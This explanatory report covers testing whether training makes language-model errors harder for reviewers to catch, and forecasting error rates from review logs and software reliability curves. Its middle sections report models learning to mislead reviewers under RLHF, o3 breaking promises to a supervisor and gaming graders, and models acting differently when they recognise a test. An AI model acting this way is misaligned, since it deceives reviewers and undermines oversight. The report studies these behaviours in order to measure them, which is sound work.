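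### Errors in the training code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave a good reason to doubt that. They reran the training on QuALITY with the general reward model and reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model answered almost every question with the same letter, "A" in some runs and "B" in others. Even the earlier version chose "B" for 88.5% of questions.

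Chandna and colleagues then found two serious problems in the code. The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument without the story, so it could judge whether an argument sounded good but not whether it was true. The model being trained did receive the story, but the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. When they asked GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. A model trained this way can't learn to be right about most questions, so it can earn more reward only by arguing better.

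Next they repaired the setup. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which required switching to the newer Llama-3.1-8B because Llama 2 can't read texts that long. They also had the model reason before it answered, and told the reward model which quotations really came from the story. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% over training, instead of staying near 50%. (Their training curves give slightly different figures, from 36% to 70%.)

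A further run kept the new model and prompts but removed the full story again. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't improve, but it can't fully explain the original pattern, although the researchers say in their summary that it does. The choice of model or the prompts must also have mattered, so the original result is fragile.

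The programming experiment had milder problems. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have rewarded dense code, which evaluators find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the experiment with these problems fixed, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if the problems explained most of the effect.

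They also didn't repeat the training with the task-specific reward model, which never saw the story either. Most importantly, they didn't repeat the human study. Accuracy rose a great deal in their repaired run, but nobody measured whether people would catch the wrong answers that remained.

A model can make fewer errors while the remaining ones become harder to notice. Suppose the repaired model's wrong answers had become as convincing as those in the original study with the general reward, so that reviewers accepted 70.2% of them instead of 46.7%. Out of 100 answers, the model would get 28 wrong instead of 51. Reviewers would accept about 20 of the wrong answers instead of 24, a drop of about a sixth, but they would mark only 8 as wrong instead of 27. Someone who counted only the marked errors would conclude that errors had fallen by 69%, when they had actually fallen by 45%.

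### The reply, and what survives

In a reply published with the critique, the original team said the setup deliberately simulated flawed supervision. They argued that real reviewers don't have time to check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the article is a reasonable stand-in for them. They also said that nobody had instructed or rewarded the model to deceive people, that reinforcement learning software commonly cuts long texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on them.

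The point about reviewers has some merit. A passage of 5,000 tokens is around 3,800 words, far more than most people can read in three minutes. Still, the evaluators could search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. As Chandna and colleagues point out, judges in the earlier studies that the team cites had help from debates and from a tool that verified quotations. The paper also didn't mention that either text was missing, and readers couldn't have guessed it from the description of the method.

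The reply is weaker on the shortened stories. Supervision is flawed when reviewers can't tell whether the model is right, even if the model itself could find out. A developer whose training software removed most of the evidence from the prompts would consider that a bug, and would probably notice when the model began answering "B" to everything.

The human measurements are still valid despite these problems. People reviewed these models' outputs blind, on matched questions, and accepted wrong answers from the trained versions considerably more often. The experiment shows that training against an automated reward can teach a model to fool people without anyone intending it, at least when the reward can't detect what is true and the model usually can't either. The programming result is the best evidence that this can happen when most tasks are intact, although nobody has shown how large the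 effect would be if the remaining problems were fixed.

The fall in catch rate of roughly 18 to 24 points doesn't carry over to ordinary training, so developers can't use it to forecast the effect in their own models. The two models were also small and much weaker than the leading models of 2026, which get more answers right but may also argue better for wrong ones.

Chandna and colleagues agree that, in theory, training on human feedback clearly gives models an incentive to mislead. They think systems trained on users' feedback, such as ratings from the people talking to a chatbot, have already learned to do so. They question whether, and how strongly, training on paid reviewers' feedback has the same effect in practice.

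### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best newer evidence on whether training teaches models to please a grader comes from the experiments on OpenAI's o3 described earlier, in which researchers changed a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports that a late version of the model broke its promise to a supervisor in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before the researchers changed its beliefs, the late version broke its promise in close to 87% of runs. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

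To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the shift towards the grader's preferred coding style averaged 33 percentage points before this training and 86 afterwards. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. For o3, preference for the grader's coding style rose clearly on two of the four main coding evaluations, but on the other two the rise was smaller and the evidence mixed.

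The grader in these experiments is an automated program, so the results don't show how often people would catch the model's errors. A model that has learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses will fool people only if they have the same weaknesses.

In some transcripts from the experiments, models recognised a conflict between users' and graders' preferences as a test and sided with the users because they expected the test to reward that. A model might likewise take more care when a prompt looks like part of an evaluation. It would then make fewer errors in the test than in ordinary use, and possibly different kinds of errors. The test tasks should therefore look as much as possible like the ones users bring.

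*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after training on human feedback and counted four kinds of misleading language. On a benchmark called Marketplace, evaluators became more satisfied, giving more than 80% of responses the top rating, while *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression, increased by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. These kinds of error are plausible candidates for substitution, since a reader who checks each sentence of a paltering answer will find nothing false. Paltering rose much less on two other benchmarks, by 7.9% on one and by 4.1% on the other, which was about political neutrality. The comparison doesn't include a catch rate, so some of the additional errors may be easy to spot.

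People do seem vulnerable to this sort of language. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, found that deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones. They compared two kinds of explanation, whereas a test of training has to compare two versions of a model. Their result is still a reason to show reviewers the model's full explanation, as in a normal review, and not just its final answer. In Wen and colleagues' control experiment, the QuALITY model learned to choose the right answer without learning to explain it better, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

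Training can also aim to make errors easier to notice. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), one model solves a problem and a second learns to rewrite the solution to be easier to check, without changing the answer. The paper reports more readable solutions with no loss of accuracy, but leaves measurements with human readers to future work. The before-and-after test would suit those measurements. If the method works for people, the catch rate on shared questions should rise.

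These results show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. A reward that is the same for right and wrong answers can make errors harder to notice. When the reward depends on correctness, accuracy improves and much of the effect on reviewers disappears. Most real training is somewhere in between, so a developer has to measure the change for its own model and reviewers.

### How many errors the test needs

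The number of wrong outputs determines how small a change the test can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in catch rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly this many wrong outputs from each version:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 50% to 30% takes about 90 wrong outputs per version, while detecting a fall from 50% to 45% takes about 1,560. Wen and colleagues had about 100 questions in each setting that both versions got wrong. With one independent verdict on each, the 23.5-point rise under the general reward has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A test of this size can show that a big effect exists but can't measure it precisely.

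The formula treats every verdict as independent, but verdicts by the same reviewer aren't, so ten reviewers who each judge a hundred outputs provide less information than a hundred reviewers who each judge ten. When Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's mistakes on the two versions of the model, the increase in mistakes for programming was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), although nine of the ten evaluators did worse on the trained model. Using the same questions for both versions, however, makes the comparison more precise, because it removes some of the variation between questions.

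The test needs more questions when models make fewer errors. If both versions get only 3% of the questions wrong, a developer needs about 52,000 questions with known answers to find 1,560 shared errors. Choosing harder questions reduces the number needed, but reviewers may catch errors on those questions at a different rate than in everyday use. A developer who chooses harder questions should therefore measure catch rates separately for each kind of task and weight them by how often each kind of error occurs in practice.

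If there is no answer key, the developer can test non-experts on tasks that experts judge reliably, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest. However, the errors that fool non-experts may not resemble those that fool everyone.

### A checklist for a valid test

- **Inspect the training inputs.** Read a sample of the prompts exactly as the software delivers them. Check that the model has enough information to find the answer and the reward model has the information a reviewer would have. Look for signs of a broken run, such as one answer chosen nearly every time.
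- **Isolate the training.** Compare two versions that differ only in the training under test. If possible, train a third version with rewards based on the known answers, to see what reinforcement learning does when the reward is right.
- **Choose the tasks in advance.** Keep them out of training, make them look like ordinary use, and make sure that reviewers can't look up the answers.
- **Match the reviewers.** Recruit people with the same expertise as those whose verdicts the developer uses in training, and give them the same time, tools and instructions.
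- **Collect new verdicts on both versions.** Hide which version wrote each output, mix the order, include right outputs, and don't show anyone the same question twice.
- **Report accuracy and acceptance separately.** Give the share of right outputs that reviewers accepted and the share of wrong ones. Give the catch rate on all errors and on the questions both versions got wrong, and count the questions that only the trained version got wrong.
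- **Compare like with like.** Separate serious errors from slight ones and one kind of task from another.
- **Set the sample size first.** Decide how large a change would alter the forecast, collect enough errors to detect it, and calculate the margin of error in a way that allows for differences between reviewers.
- **Repeat the test after major changes.** A catch rate measured on one version may not hold for the next, particularly if the reward model or the reviewers have changed.

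## Keeping an error record that supports a forecast

If reviewers find 40 errors in March and 20 in April, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have checked half as many outputs. A developer can't forecast from a count of errors without knowing how much reviewing produced it. The record therefore has to include every output that reviewers checked, even those in which they found nothing. For each output, the developer should log:

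- the model version that wrote it, the conversation it came from and its place in that conversation
- the kind of task, and why someone chose this output for review
- who reviewed it and how long they took
- the type and severity of any error, and whether reviewers had found the same error before

For each round of training, the developer should also record which findings went into the training data and whether the reward model or the reviewers' guidelines changed. It should keep the outputs themselves so that people can judge them again later.

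A short log might look like this, with severity running from 1 to 3:

| Output | Version | Conversation, turn | Task | Reviewer | Minutes | Error | Severity | Found before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | A, 1 | Tax | Ana | 6 | None | | |
| 2 | 3 | A, 2 | Tax | Ana | 5 | Wrong tax threshold | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | A, 3 | Tax | Ana | 2 | Total calculated from that threshold | 3 | No |
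| 4 | 3 | B, 1 | Law | Ben | 9 | Invented court case | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | C, 1 | Medicine | Ben | 8 | Invented clinical trial | 2 | No |
| 6 | 4 | D, 1 | Law | Ana | 4 | None | | |
| 7 | 4 | E, 1 | Law | Cem | 3 | Real case that doesn't support the claim | 2 | No |
| 8 | 4 | F, 1 | Medicine | Cem | 3 | None | | |

Eight outputs are far too few for a forecast, but they show how much the measured improvement depends on review time and on how errors are counted. Reviewers found errors in four of version 3's five outputs and in one of version 4's three, so errors per output fell by 58%. But they spent 30 minutes on version 3 and only 10 on version 4, so errors per hour of review fell only from eight to six. If version 3's wrong threshold and the total calculated from it count as one error, both versions had six errors per hour.

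### Exposure and the choice of outputs

Developers can measure exposure in outputs, conversations, completed tasks or hours of review. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support chatbot that handles billing disputes. One dispute may take several turns, so the developer has to decide when a task ends and how to count a customer who gives up halfway. The developer also has to decide whether declining to answer is an error. It is safest to log several measures of exposure and see later which gives the best forecasts, as engineers at the computer maker Tandem did.

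The reason for choosing an output for review matters because people often look for errors where they expect to find them. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which hunts for faults so that engineers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. Attempts to break a model are debug testing, so the share that succeed is weak evidence of everyday error rates.

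A developer can combine errors from outputs reviewed at different rates into one estimate if it knows how likely each output was to be chosen for review. If reviewers check one in ten legal answers and one in a thousand emails, each error found in a legal answer counts as about ten, and each error found in an email counts as about a thousand. This weighting can't estimate errors on tasks that nobody sampled.

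### Errors that come and go

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a prompt wrong once and right the next time, unlike an ordinary program, where a bug usually recurs whenever someone repeats the same steps. The log should therefore treat an error as a probability and record, for example, three failures in twenty tries.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, so these figures don't estimate error rates in everyday use. But they show that a model can pass a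 one-try test of a task it doesn't reliably get right.

Other errors tend to recur when a model retries the same problem. In one experiment in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of a set of Python problems on the first try and 49.4% within three tries. When it failed a problem once, it usually failed it on all three tries. If the tries had been independent, each with a 47.1% chance of success, it would have solved about 85% of the problems within three tries.

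Retesting a prompt once can't distinguish these cases. An error that occurs on 20% of tries has an 80% chance of not showing up in one retest, and it takes 14 retests to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%.

Single retests also exaggerate repairs. Imagine 1,000 prompts, each of which a model gets wrong 10% of the time. A first run produces about 100 failures. If the developer runs those 100 prompts again without further training, about 90 will succeed, which looks like a 90% repair rate. Chance may therefore explain part of Llama 2's apparent repair rate, which was also about 90%. To measure how much the training repaired, the developer should run the logged prompts several times on both the old version and the new one.

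The log also needs the exact prompt, because small changes to it can greatly affect a model's answers. Zhao cites experiments in which changing only a prompt's format shifted a Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

### Each round as a new release

Retraining can change a model's answer to any prompt, so each round is more like releasing a new program than repairing an old one. The developer should therefore keep a separate count of reviewed outputs for each version. Five thousand outputs from version 3 with no recorded errors are evidence about version 4 only to the extent that the two versions behave alike.

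To check how similar successive versions of a model are, the developer can run every new version on the same sample of old prompts, including prompts that the old version answered correctly. If training fixes 30 errors in the sample and introduces 20, the total falls by only 10, and a developer that logged only the total would conclude that training had changed very little.

Repeat findings of an error in a language model are useful because they show how often the error occurs and whether training has made it rarer. Software testers, by contrast, often discard a second report of the same bug, since one is enough to get it fixed.

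For Zhao, a version includes the trained model as well as the instructions that the developer gives it, the documents it can search, the filters on its outputs and the system that routes requests. Everything except the model can change between rounds of training. Reviewers' guidelines need version numbers of their own, because stricter or looser guidelines change the measured error rate even if the model stays the same.

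### Grouping errors into types

People can sort the same errors into types differently, and every later count depends on how they do it. The five errors in the sample log could be five types, each seen once, or two types, wrong figures and bad citations, each seen more than once. Estimates of the chance of meeting a new type rely on the number of types seen only once, so the two groupings would lead to very different forecasts.

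Broad types can also hide the substitution of one error for another. Suppose training between versions 3 and 4 targeted invented court cases. That training may have produced version 4's error, citing a real case that doesn't support the claim. With broad types, the log would record this error only as another bad citation.

*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between individual failures, the labels researchers give them, their underlying causes and their fixes. These don't match one to one. For example, giving a model a Python interpreter can reduce errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates.

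Labels may also be a poor guide to causes. Arbuzov and colleagues cite research in which two labels, AssertionError and NameError, covered 86% of failures on a set of programming problems. But an AssertionError usually means only that the program gave a wrong answer in a test, which can happen for many reasons.

They nevertheless propose that types mostly recur, and that new ones appear more and more slowly. Their postulate applies within a fixed setting, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction:

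types found after T failures ≤ A + σ ln T

A and σ are constants for that setting, and the number of types also has an upper limit. With σ = 1.85, the suggested planning value, finding five more types would take about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more would take about 220 times as many, if the count grows as fast as the bound.

Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the number of types might instead grow as a power of T, as the number of different words does in a growing collection of text. If a developer has found 17 types in 10,000 failures, the logarithmic rule predicts about 26 types after a million failures, while growth with the square root of T predicts 170.

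Nobody has published the curve that would settle this for language models. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated σ from the final sizes of existing lists, which have roughly 8 to 20 categories for between 10,000 and 300,000 failures. Those lists may be short because people find short lists convenient. The postulate also defines a fixed setting by its tasks, users and evaluators, but not by the model, so training against detection could create new types of failure in a setting that still counts as fixed.

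A developer with a good log can measure the curve for its own model by drawing increasingly large random samples of one version's findings and counting the error types in each. For that it needs narrow labels with written definitions, because it can merge narrow types later but would have to reread the outputs to split broad ones. Two people should label some of the same errors independently to see whether they agree. If the definitions change, someone has to relabel the old findings.

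### Task mix and users

The operational profile turns error rates on separate tasks into the rate that users experience:

overall error rate = sum over tasks of (share of use × error rate on that task)

The paper on the hierarchical approach shows how much the shares can matter. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 90.9% right on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 10% of its work resembles the harder test, the formula gives an error rate of about 13%. If 90% does, the rate is about 41%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change raises the error rate only from about 11% to 15%. The shares in the paper are illustrative and not based on data on real use.

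The statistical model uses results on one task to inform estimates for related tasks as well. Results on Python might help estimate the error rate on C++, where reviewers have checked few outputs, but wouldn't affect the estimate for law. To do the same, a developer needs to log both the broad field and the narrower task.

Users bring different mixes of tasks, and Zhao points out that they also phrase the same task differently and need different things from the answer. A developer should therefore estimate a separate profile for each important group of users and update it as the group's habits change.

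The profile also helps a developer decide which repairs are worth making, since users may hardly ever encounter some errors. Zhao cites a classic analysis of nine IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use.

### Errors within one conversation

A wrong tax threshold early in a conversation can spoil every later answer that relies on it. Reviewers who check ten outputs from that conversation may find nine errors that all come from one mistake. If the developer treats these errors as independent, its margin of error will be too small.

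A standard correction for correlated errors divides the number of outputs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per conversation and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same conversation. With ten outputs per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, 2,000 outputs provide about as much information as 540 independent ones, and the margin of error is nearly double what it would be if all 2,000 were independent.

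Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, looked for such clusters by giving models long series of test questions without clearing the conversation. They fitted a statistical model in which a conversation moves between hidden states with different success rates. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on reading questions, they estimated three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. Each state tended to persist, and a spell in the worst one would last about 16 questions on average. They conclude that assuming independence can make reliability estimates overconfident.

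Their own checks leave the size of the effect uncertain. Extra states barely improved predictions of later answers, and a single state gave the best predictions in two of the four combinations of model and subject. Shuffling the answers made the range of uncertainty slightly wider, when it should have narrowed it by breaking up any clusters. Much of that range may therefore come from the flexibility of the statistical model. Real conversations could show stronger dependence because, unlike test questions, people's messages build on earlier answers.

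The log should record where each conversation starts and ends, the order of the outputs, and any point where the model's context was cleared. The developer can then calculate margins of error from whole conversations.

### Record faults that look like improvement

Several changes in the review process can make the number of findings fall while the model stays the same:

- Reviewers spend less time on each output. If they catch 60% of errors in ten minutes but only 40% in five, halving the time cuts findings by a third.
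- The prompts get easier. If a model makes errors in 12% of legal answers and 2% of emails, cutting the legal share from half to a fifth lowers the overall rate from 7% to 4%.
- Reviewers get tired. The log should include the time of each review, so that the developer can compare findings from the start and end of a shift. It should also assign outputs in random order, or the hardest ones may all come last.
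- New reviewers replace stricter ones. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites an analysis of British medical exams in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. In another study it cites, 28 graders of computing work shared a rubric but hardly agreed at all, and were inconsistent when they regraded their own work. Old and new reviewers should therefore judge some of the same outputs before the handover.
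- Reviewers file new errors under old types. The total stays the same, but new types seem to stop appearing.

A developer can detect most of these faults by mixing fresh outputs from the previous version into the current review, using the same prompts for both versions and hiding which version wrote each output. Suppose reviewers found 40 errors per thousand outputs in version 3 last month, but now find 25 per thousand in version 3 and 20 in version 4. Comparing version 4 with last month's result suggests that errors have halved, but the current review shows a fall of only 20%. The 20% figure also assumes that version 4's errors are as easy to notice as version 3's, which the developer can check only on tasks with known answers.

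## Fitting a growth curve to the errors found

A developer that knows how much review lay behind each finding can fit a curve to its record and extend it. The best-known curve comes from Goel and Okumoto, who published it in 1979 for ordinary software. They assumed that testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number left. If a program starts with a faults and testers have found m of them after an amount of testing t, then

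dm/dt = b(a − m)

where b is the rate at which testers find each remaining fault. The number left therefore shrinks by the same percentage in every unit of testing, which gives

faults left = a − m(t) = ae^(−bt)

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

With b = 0.1 per week, testers find just under 10% of the remaining faults each week and half of them in about seven weeks.

Real counts scatter around the curve, so the model treats the number of faults found in any period as random, with an average equal to the curve's rise over that period. Pai (2013), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, notes that Jelinski and Moranda's earlier model gives the same curve but takes the initial number of faults as fixed, whereas *a* in the Goel-Okumoto model is an average.

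In *Software Reliability Theory*, Lyu (2002) defines *a* as the number of failures that testers would detect if they could test forever. That number equals the number of faults in the program only if this kind of testing would eventually reveal every fault.

### Estimating a and b

Engineers usually estimate a and b in one of two ways. Least squares picks the values that bring the curve as close as possible to the recorded totals. If testers had found fᵢ faults by time tᵢ, it minimises

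Σ (fᵢ − a(1 − e^(−btᵢ)))²

Maximum likelihood picks the values that would have made the recorded counts most probable. If testers found f faults in a total time T, it gives

a = f ÷ (1 − e^(−bT))

so the fitted curve ends exactly at the number found. The estimate of b depends on how early the findings came. If their average time is less than half of T, the findings have slowed down and a has a finite estimate. If the average is at T/2 or later, the findings haven't slowed, and the method can't put any limit on the number of faults.

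Lyu reports that critics of the exponential model have run into this problem and also its opposite, where the estimated total is barely above the number of errors already found. The second result is more dangerous for a developer because it makes it look as if few errors remain.

### Other curves and what they assume

S-shaped curves start slowly, steepen and then flatten. The version based on Goel and Okumoto's model is

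m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt))

and findings speed up until t = 1/b. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, a report on testing at the computer maker Tandem, gives two reasons why early testing might be less productive. The first tests may repeat what the programmers have already tried, or faults elsewhere in the system may stop the tests from running properly. Reviewers who are still learning their guidelines could produce a similar slow start.

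The shape of a fitted curve can be misleading. *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) fitted a logistic model, another S-shaped type, to 14 days of failures from an IBM data set. The fitted curve only got steeper over those 14 days, but when Huynh extended it to 21 days, it began to flatten at about day 14.6, just after the data ended. That turning point came from the formula, with no observations to support it. Huynh also tried a procedure for inferring the number of turning points in the true curve behind simulated failure records. In one group of 200 records, it produced a single answer for only 22, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

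Littlewood's Pareto model drops the assumption that all faults are equally easy to find. It lets the rate at which testers find each fault vary according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, with parameters α and β. Averaging over those rates gives

m(t) = a(1 − (1 + t/β)^(−α))

Testers find the easy faults first, so the remaining faults are on average harder to find and the curve has a long tail. The total number of faults is finite but can be far higher than the number found.

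Lyu shows how the exponential curve relates to this. For any finite set of faults with constant rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the expected number found is

m(t) = Σ (1 − e^(−λᵢt))

Goel and Okumoto's curve is exact if all the rates are equal. Otherwise it is a first approximation, and the main correction grows with the variance of the rates. The earlier formula for selective removal depends on the variance in catch rates in a similar way.

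Other models do not assume a finite number of faults. Wagner and Fischer (2016), in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, rank faults from most to least likely to cause a failure and assume that this likelihood falls by a constant ratio from one fault to the next. They based this assumption on telecommunications projects at Siemens. They allow for infinitely many faults because repairs and updates keep adding new ones.

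The Musa-Okumoto logarithmic model is the most common of this kind. It assumes that each fault found lowers the rate of finding by the same percentage. If λ₀ is the initial rate and θ sets the size of the drop, then

rate = λ₀e^(−θm)

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt)

In this model, the rate at which reviewers find errors keeps falling but never reaches zero, so there is no total, a, to estimate and no number of remaining errors to report. A developer using it would instead forecast how many errors reviewers will find in, say, the next 10,000 outputs. The formula has the same logarithmic form as the rule Arbuzov and colleagues proposed for new types of error.

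### The Tandem releases

Tandem's customers needed their computers to run without interruption, so the company wanted to know how many faults it was about to ship. Wood fitted curves to data from the final test period of four software releases and compared the forecasts with the number of faults found in the first year after release. To protect confidential data, he rescaled all the numbers so that Release 1 had 10,000 hours of testing and 100 faults. He counted only the two most serious of Tandem's four grades of fault, because testers rarely reported the others.

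His standard method used least squares to fit the Goel-Okumoto curve to weekly totals, measuring time in the hours that computers spent running tests. For Release 1, it predicted 133 faults in total. Testers had found 100, so the forecast was 33 more, and 34 turned up in the first year.

A curve with a = 133 that passes through 100 faults at 10,000 hours has b = 0.00014 per hour. It also passes very close to the 69 faults that testers had found by 5,218 hours. On this curve, another 5,000 hours of testing would have found about half of the remaining 33 faults.

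| Release | Found in testing | Forecast total | Forecast remaining | Found in first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 133 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 184 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 84 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 52 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 181 | 214 | 33 | 28 |

Release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used. Release 3 was much the same software with some additions, and its testing began before testing of Release 2 had finished. Wood therefore treated the two as one program that received new code partway through. He fitted one curve to the faults found before the new code arrived and another to those found afterwards. Then he moved each earlier fault from its actual time t to the time τ at which the second curve would have reached the same count:

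a₂(1 − e^(−b₂τ)) = a₁(1 − e^(−b₁t))

He also moved the later faults forward to close the gap and fitted a single curve to the adjusted times. This gave an estimate of 214 faults in total, with 33 still to find. Customers and Tandem's staff then found 28.

These forecasts are impressive, but they are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Wood concedes that he didn't apply one method consistently. He built the combined model for Releases 2 and 3, and added test hours from other teams for Release 4. He says he made these changes while developing the models, because the differences between releases were evident during testing. But he also says he examined Release 2 in detail because its forecast was much too high, so he seems to have worked out at least part of the reasoning after seeing the result.

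Release 2 also shows that use may not reveal every fault present. It had so few customers that only 8 faults might have turned up even if 64 were there. A developer would face the same problem if it tried out a new model on a small group of users and took the lack of complaints as confirmation of its forecast.

Wood says that the faults customers found tended to involve configurations that Tandem's testers could hardly reproduce, such as a very large system running for months. But a curve fitted to test results estimates the faults that more testing of the same kind would find. If many of the 34 faults in Release 1 were ones that those tests would have missed, the close match with the forecast of 33 was partly luck.

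### How much the choices matter

Wood tried nine curves on Release 1. Two of them were more general versions of the Goel-Okumoto curve and gave identical results. The table shows how much the results from some of the others differed, although all were fitted to the same data.

| Curve | Forecast total at week 10 | At week 14 | At week 20 | Remaining at week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped Goel-Okumoto | 71 | 91 | 102 | 2 |
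| Gompertz (S-shaped) | 96 | 107 | 112 | 12 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 98 | 129 | 133 | 33 |
| Musa-Okumoto logarithmic | 140 | 161 | 160 | 60 |
| Pareto | 757 | 735 | 462 | 362 |

The true figure, counting the first year of use, was 134. Forecasts from the same 20 weeks of testing ranged from 2 to 362 remaining faults. At week 10, the S-shaped curve gave a total of 71, although testers had already found 75. This can happen because least squares doesn't require the curve to pass through the latest count.

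The logarithmic figure needs some care because that model predicts no finite total number of faults. Wood used the Goel-Okumoto curve to calculate when 90% of the remaining faults would have been found, then took the logarithmic curve's value at that time. He suspects this may be why the logarithmic model did fairly well.

Wood concluded that the Goel-Okumoto curve was significantly better for Tandem's data than the others. The S-shaped curves were a poor choice because they assume that the rate of discovery rises at first, and Tandem's had fallen steadily. The Pareto forecast is hard to refute, though, because if Release 1 contained hundreds of faults as rare as the rarest ones in the IBM products described earlier, a year of use would reveal almost none of them. The Goel-Okumoto curve best forecast the faults people would find, which was what Tandem needed to plan its support work.

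The measure of exposure mattered just as much. When Wood replaced computing hours with calendar time for Release 4, the calculation didn't settle on a forecast until week 15. Over the next five weeks, the forecast total went from 457 to 178, 125, 101 and 85. With computing hours, it stayed between 48 and 52, close to the 51 faults eventually found. Calendar time keeps running when a serious fault or a scheduling conflict stops the tests, so a week with little testing can make the program look reliable.

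Counting test cases also failed. For Release 3, it gave a forecast of 132 faults in total, while computing hours gave 84. The number eventually found was 81. Testers ran many short, simple tests early on, and these were less likely to find a fault than the long ones.

Other choices made less difference. Wood counted hours spent on repeated tests at half their value because he expected them to find fewer new faults, but the forecast for Release 1 rose to 159 and became less accurate. He also fitted curves to raw problem reports, of which 30% to 40% were duplicates or not faults, and multiplied the result by the usual share of genuine faults. For Release 2 this gave a total of 171 instead of 184. This method was faster because it avoided waiting for programmers, who took about two weeks to analyse 90% of the reports. An AI developer could likewise fit a curve to reviewers' unconfirmed flags,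 provided the share of false alarms stays steady.

The margin of error is wide even with the right curve. For Release 4, maximum likelihood gave a 90% range of 51 to 106 total faults, which would leave 9 to 64 beyond the 42 that testers had found. Wood preferred least squares, which gave much narrower ranges, but he didn't find those ranges credible because for three weeks they excluded the method's own final estimate.

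### Stable forecasts can still be wrong

Wood considered a model useful only if its forecast stabilized during testing and came reasonably close to what people later found. As a rule of thumb, he wanted the forecast total to change by no more than 10% from week to week.

Most of Tandem's forecasts settled after about 60% of the calendar test period, or 70% of the computing hours. Earlier forecasts could be erratic. At week 7 of Release 3, Wood's forecast was 5,000 total faults when he entered the test hours and 400 when he entered the same hours as percentages of the plan. The units shouldn't affect the answer, so the software was clearly not finding the best fit reliably. Even the later forecasts for Release 3 fell from 163 to 107, 93, 87 and 84 over the last five weeks.

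A forecast must settle before it can support a decision, but it may still be wrong after it settles. The forecast total for Release 2 stayed between 178 and 184 for the last eight weeks, but only 8 of the 64 further faults it predicted then appeared. The S-shaped curve's forecast for Release 1 changed by only three faults between weeks 17 and 20, yet it missed nearly all of the 34 faults that came later.

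Rerunning old tests can make forecasts look stable. Tandem kept adding to its library of tests, but Wood remarks that "the code also learns the old tests", meaning that programmers have already repaired the faults those tests can find. This is an example of selective removal in ordinary software, and as a result, rerunning the tests adds hours of testing without failures, which flattens the curve.

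Chen, Lyu and Wong (2001), in *Effect of Code Coverage on Software Reliability Measurement*, call the same problem saturation. Every testing technique can reveal only some of a program's faults, and once it has found those, more testing of the same kind makes the program seem more reliable than it is. In their simulation, after 270,000 units of testing, the Goel-Okumoto model overestimated the chance of failure-free operation by 34% and the logarithmic model by 12%. They corrected for this by giving less weight to any test that neither caused a failure nor ran a new part of the program. This removed nearly all of the overestimate in the simulation but helped much less with a real aircraft landing program.

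A developer could give less weight to reviews of prompts that closely resemble earlier ones. That would help with errors in tasks that nobody had reviewed, but not with errors that reviewers had seen and accepted, because there is no measure of coverage for what reviewers fail to recognise.

### The curve on eighty easy errors and twenty hard ones

In the earlier example, reviewers caught 80% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones. If they check 1,000 outputs in each round, they find 66, 14.6 and 4.2 errors in the first three rounds under selective removal, or 84.8 in total.

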